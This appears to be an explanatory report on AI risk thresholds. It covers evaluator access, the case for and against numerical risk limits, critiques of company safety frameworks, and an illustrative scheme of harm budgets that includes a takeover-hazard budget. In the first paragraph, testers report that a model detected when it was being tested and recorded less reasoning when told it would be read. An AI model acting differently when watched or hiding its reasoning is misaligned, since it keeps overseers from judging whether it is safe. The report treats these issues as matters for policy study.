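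Evaluators inside the company can see more, but they face obstacles too. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access the companies promised. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

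*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives several reasons to set numerical limits on risk despite these problems. A limit can direct safety spending to where it prevents the most harm. A company that sets the limit before seeing its test results will find it harder to justify accepting a bad result. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to replace early safeguards with better ones.

The same paper gives arguments against such limits. Risk estimates are unreliable, and a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. A general-purpose model also has so many uses that it is hard to weigh all the harms against all the benefits. The paper therefore treats the acceptable level of risk mainly as a guide for setting capability thresholds, much as American nuclear regulators use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

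Collman, Rogero and Brewer, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, want companies to publish numbers now. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a way to estimate probabilities. The frameworks also tended to assume that a model could do no more than it had done in tests, which show only the minimum it can do. They made little allowance for dangers nobody had thought of.

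Companies would object that any number would be a guess. Collman and colleagues reply that other people can at least criticise a published guess, and the company can update it. They also expect honest numbers to show that building ever stronger models is unacceptable, which would give companies a reason not to publish any. The problem continued after their review. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the frameworks used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

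Publishing a risk estimate is easier to defend than using it as a permit. A published estimate can expose weak reasoning even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, but a permit based on an estimate that is ten times too low allows ten times the intended risk. Even so, Mowshowitz doubts that a law can specify a risk report that companies cannot game, and points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy.

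These difficulties have made the AI Futures Project less confident in its idea of a monthly limit on risk. By December 2026, Lifland preferred limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models judged too risky. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block a model, even though its decisions will be contested. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests a mixed approach, in which the government would specify when automated AI research becomes dangerous and give companies that pass that point incentives to shift resources.

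Frequent, repairable harms are much easier to measure. If an assessor predicts 50 hospital outages next year, anyone can count the outages and judge the prediction. A year without incident doesn't test an estimate of takeover risk in the same way.

### Two accounts

A regulator could therefore keep separate accounts for repairable and residual harm. The rule below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers.

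Suppose a country lets AI agents update patients' records and measures the resulting harm in money. The first account allows at most $120 million of repairable harm to await repair at any time, which is the amount the country's clerks can repair in a year. This allowance renews as they make repairs. The second account caps residual harm at $250 million over ten years, and the regulator never restores any part of that allowance once it is used.

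A company applies to deploy an agent that it expects to cause $100 million of harm in a year. Drills suggest that clerks can repair 80 percent of the harm, so the regulator charges $80 million to the allowance and $20 million to the total. At the end of the year, auditors find that the clerks have repaired only $70 million of the $80 million and that the other $10 million is permanent.

| | Left in the renewable allowance | Left in the residual total |
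|---|---|---|
| At the start | $120 million | $250 million |
| After approval | $40 million | $230 million |
| After the audit | $120 million | $220 million |

During the year, the company cannot deploy a second agent of the same kind, because the $40 million left in the allowance is not enough. After the audit, nothing is waiting for repair, so the allowance is full again. But the failed repairs now count permanently toward the residual total.

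The remaining $220 million must last nine years, or about $24 million a year if the country spreads it evenly. If clerks again repair only 70 percent of the harm, the country can permit about $81 million of harm next year instead of $100 million. If they repair 80 percent, it can permit $122 million. The rules tighten or loosen depending on how much harm is actually repaired, so the regulator does not have to predict years ahead whether repair will improve.

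An even split keeps the example simple, but the two accounts need different schedules. The allowance can stay the same each year, like a software team's error budget, and grow only when the country trains more clerks. The residual total is a fixed stock, so under Hotelling's rule its price should rise over time.

Companies would have a reason to describe permanent harm as repairable, because the allowance for repairable harm refills. Counting failed repairs toward the residual total weakens that incentive, provided the regulator sets a deadline for each repair and auditors check samples for unreported harm. A leak should count toward the residual total from the day it happens.

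Takeover risk needs its own budget, measured in cumulative hazard, because no sum of money could repair the loss. Surviving a year would not restore any of the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.10 and three assessors put the hazard at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 a month. The AI Futures Project suggested using a weighted average of such estimates. With equal weights, the regulator would deduct 0.0043 a month and the budget would last 23 months. If the regulator used the highest estimate instead, the budget would last ten months, and companies could extend it only by reducing the risk or producing evidence that convinced the most worried assessor. That would give one assessor a great deal of power, so with a larger panel the regulator might use the second-highest estimate.
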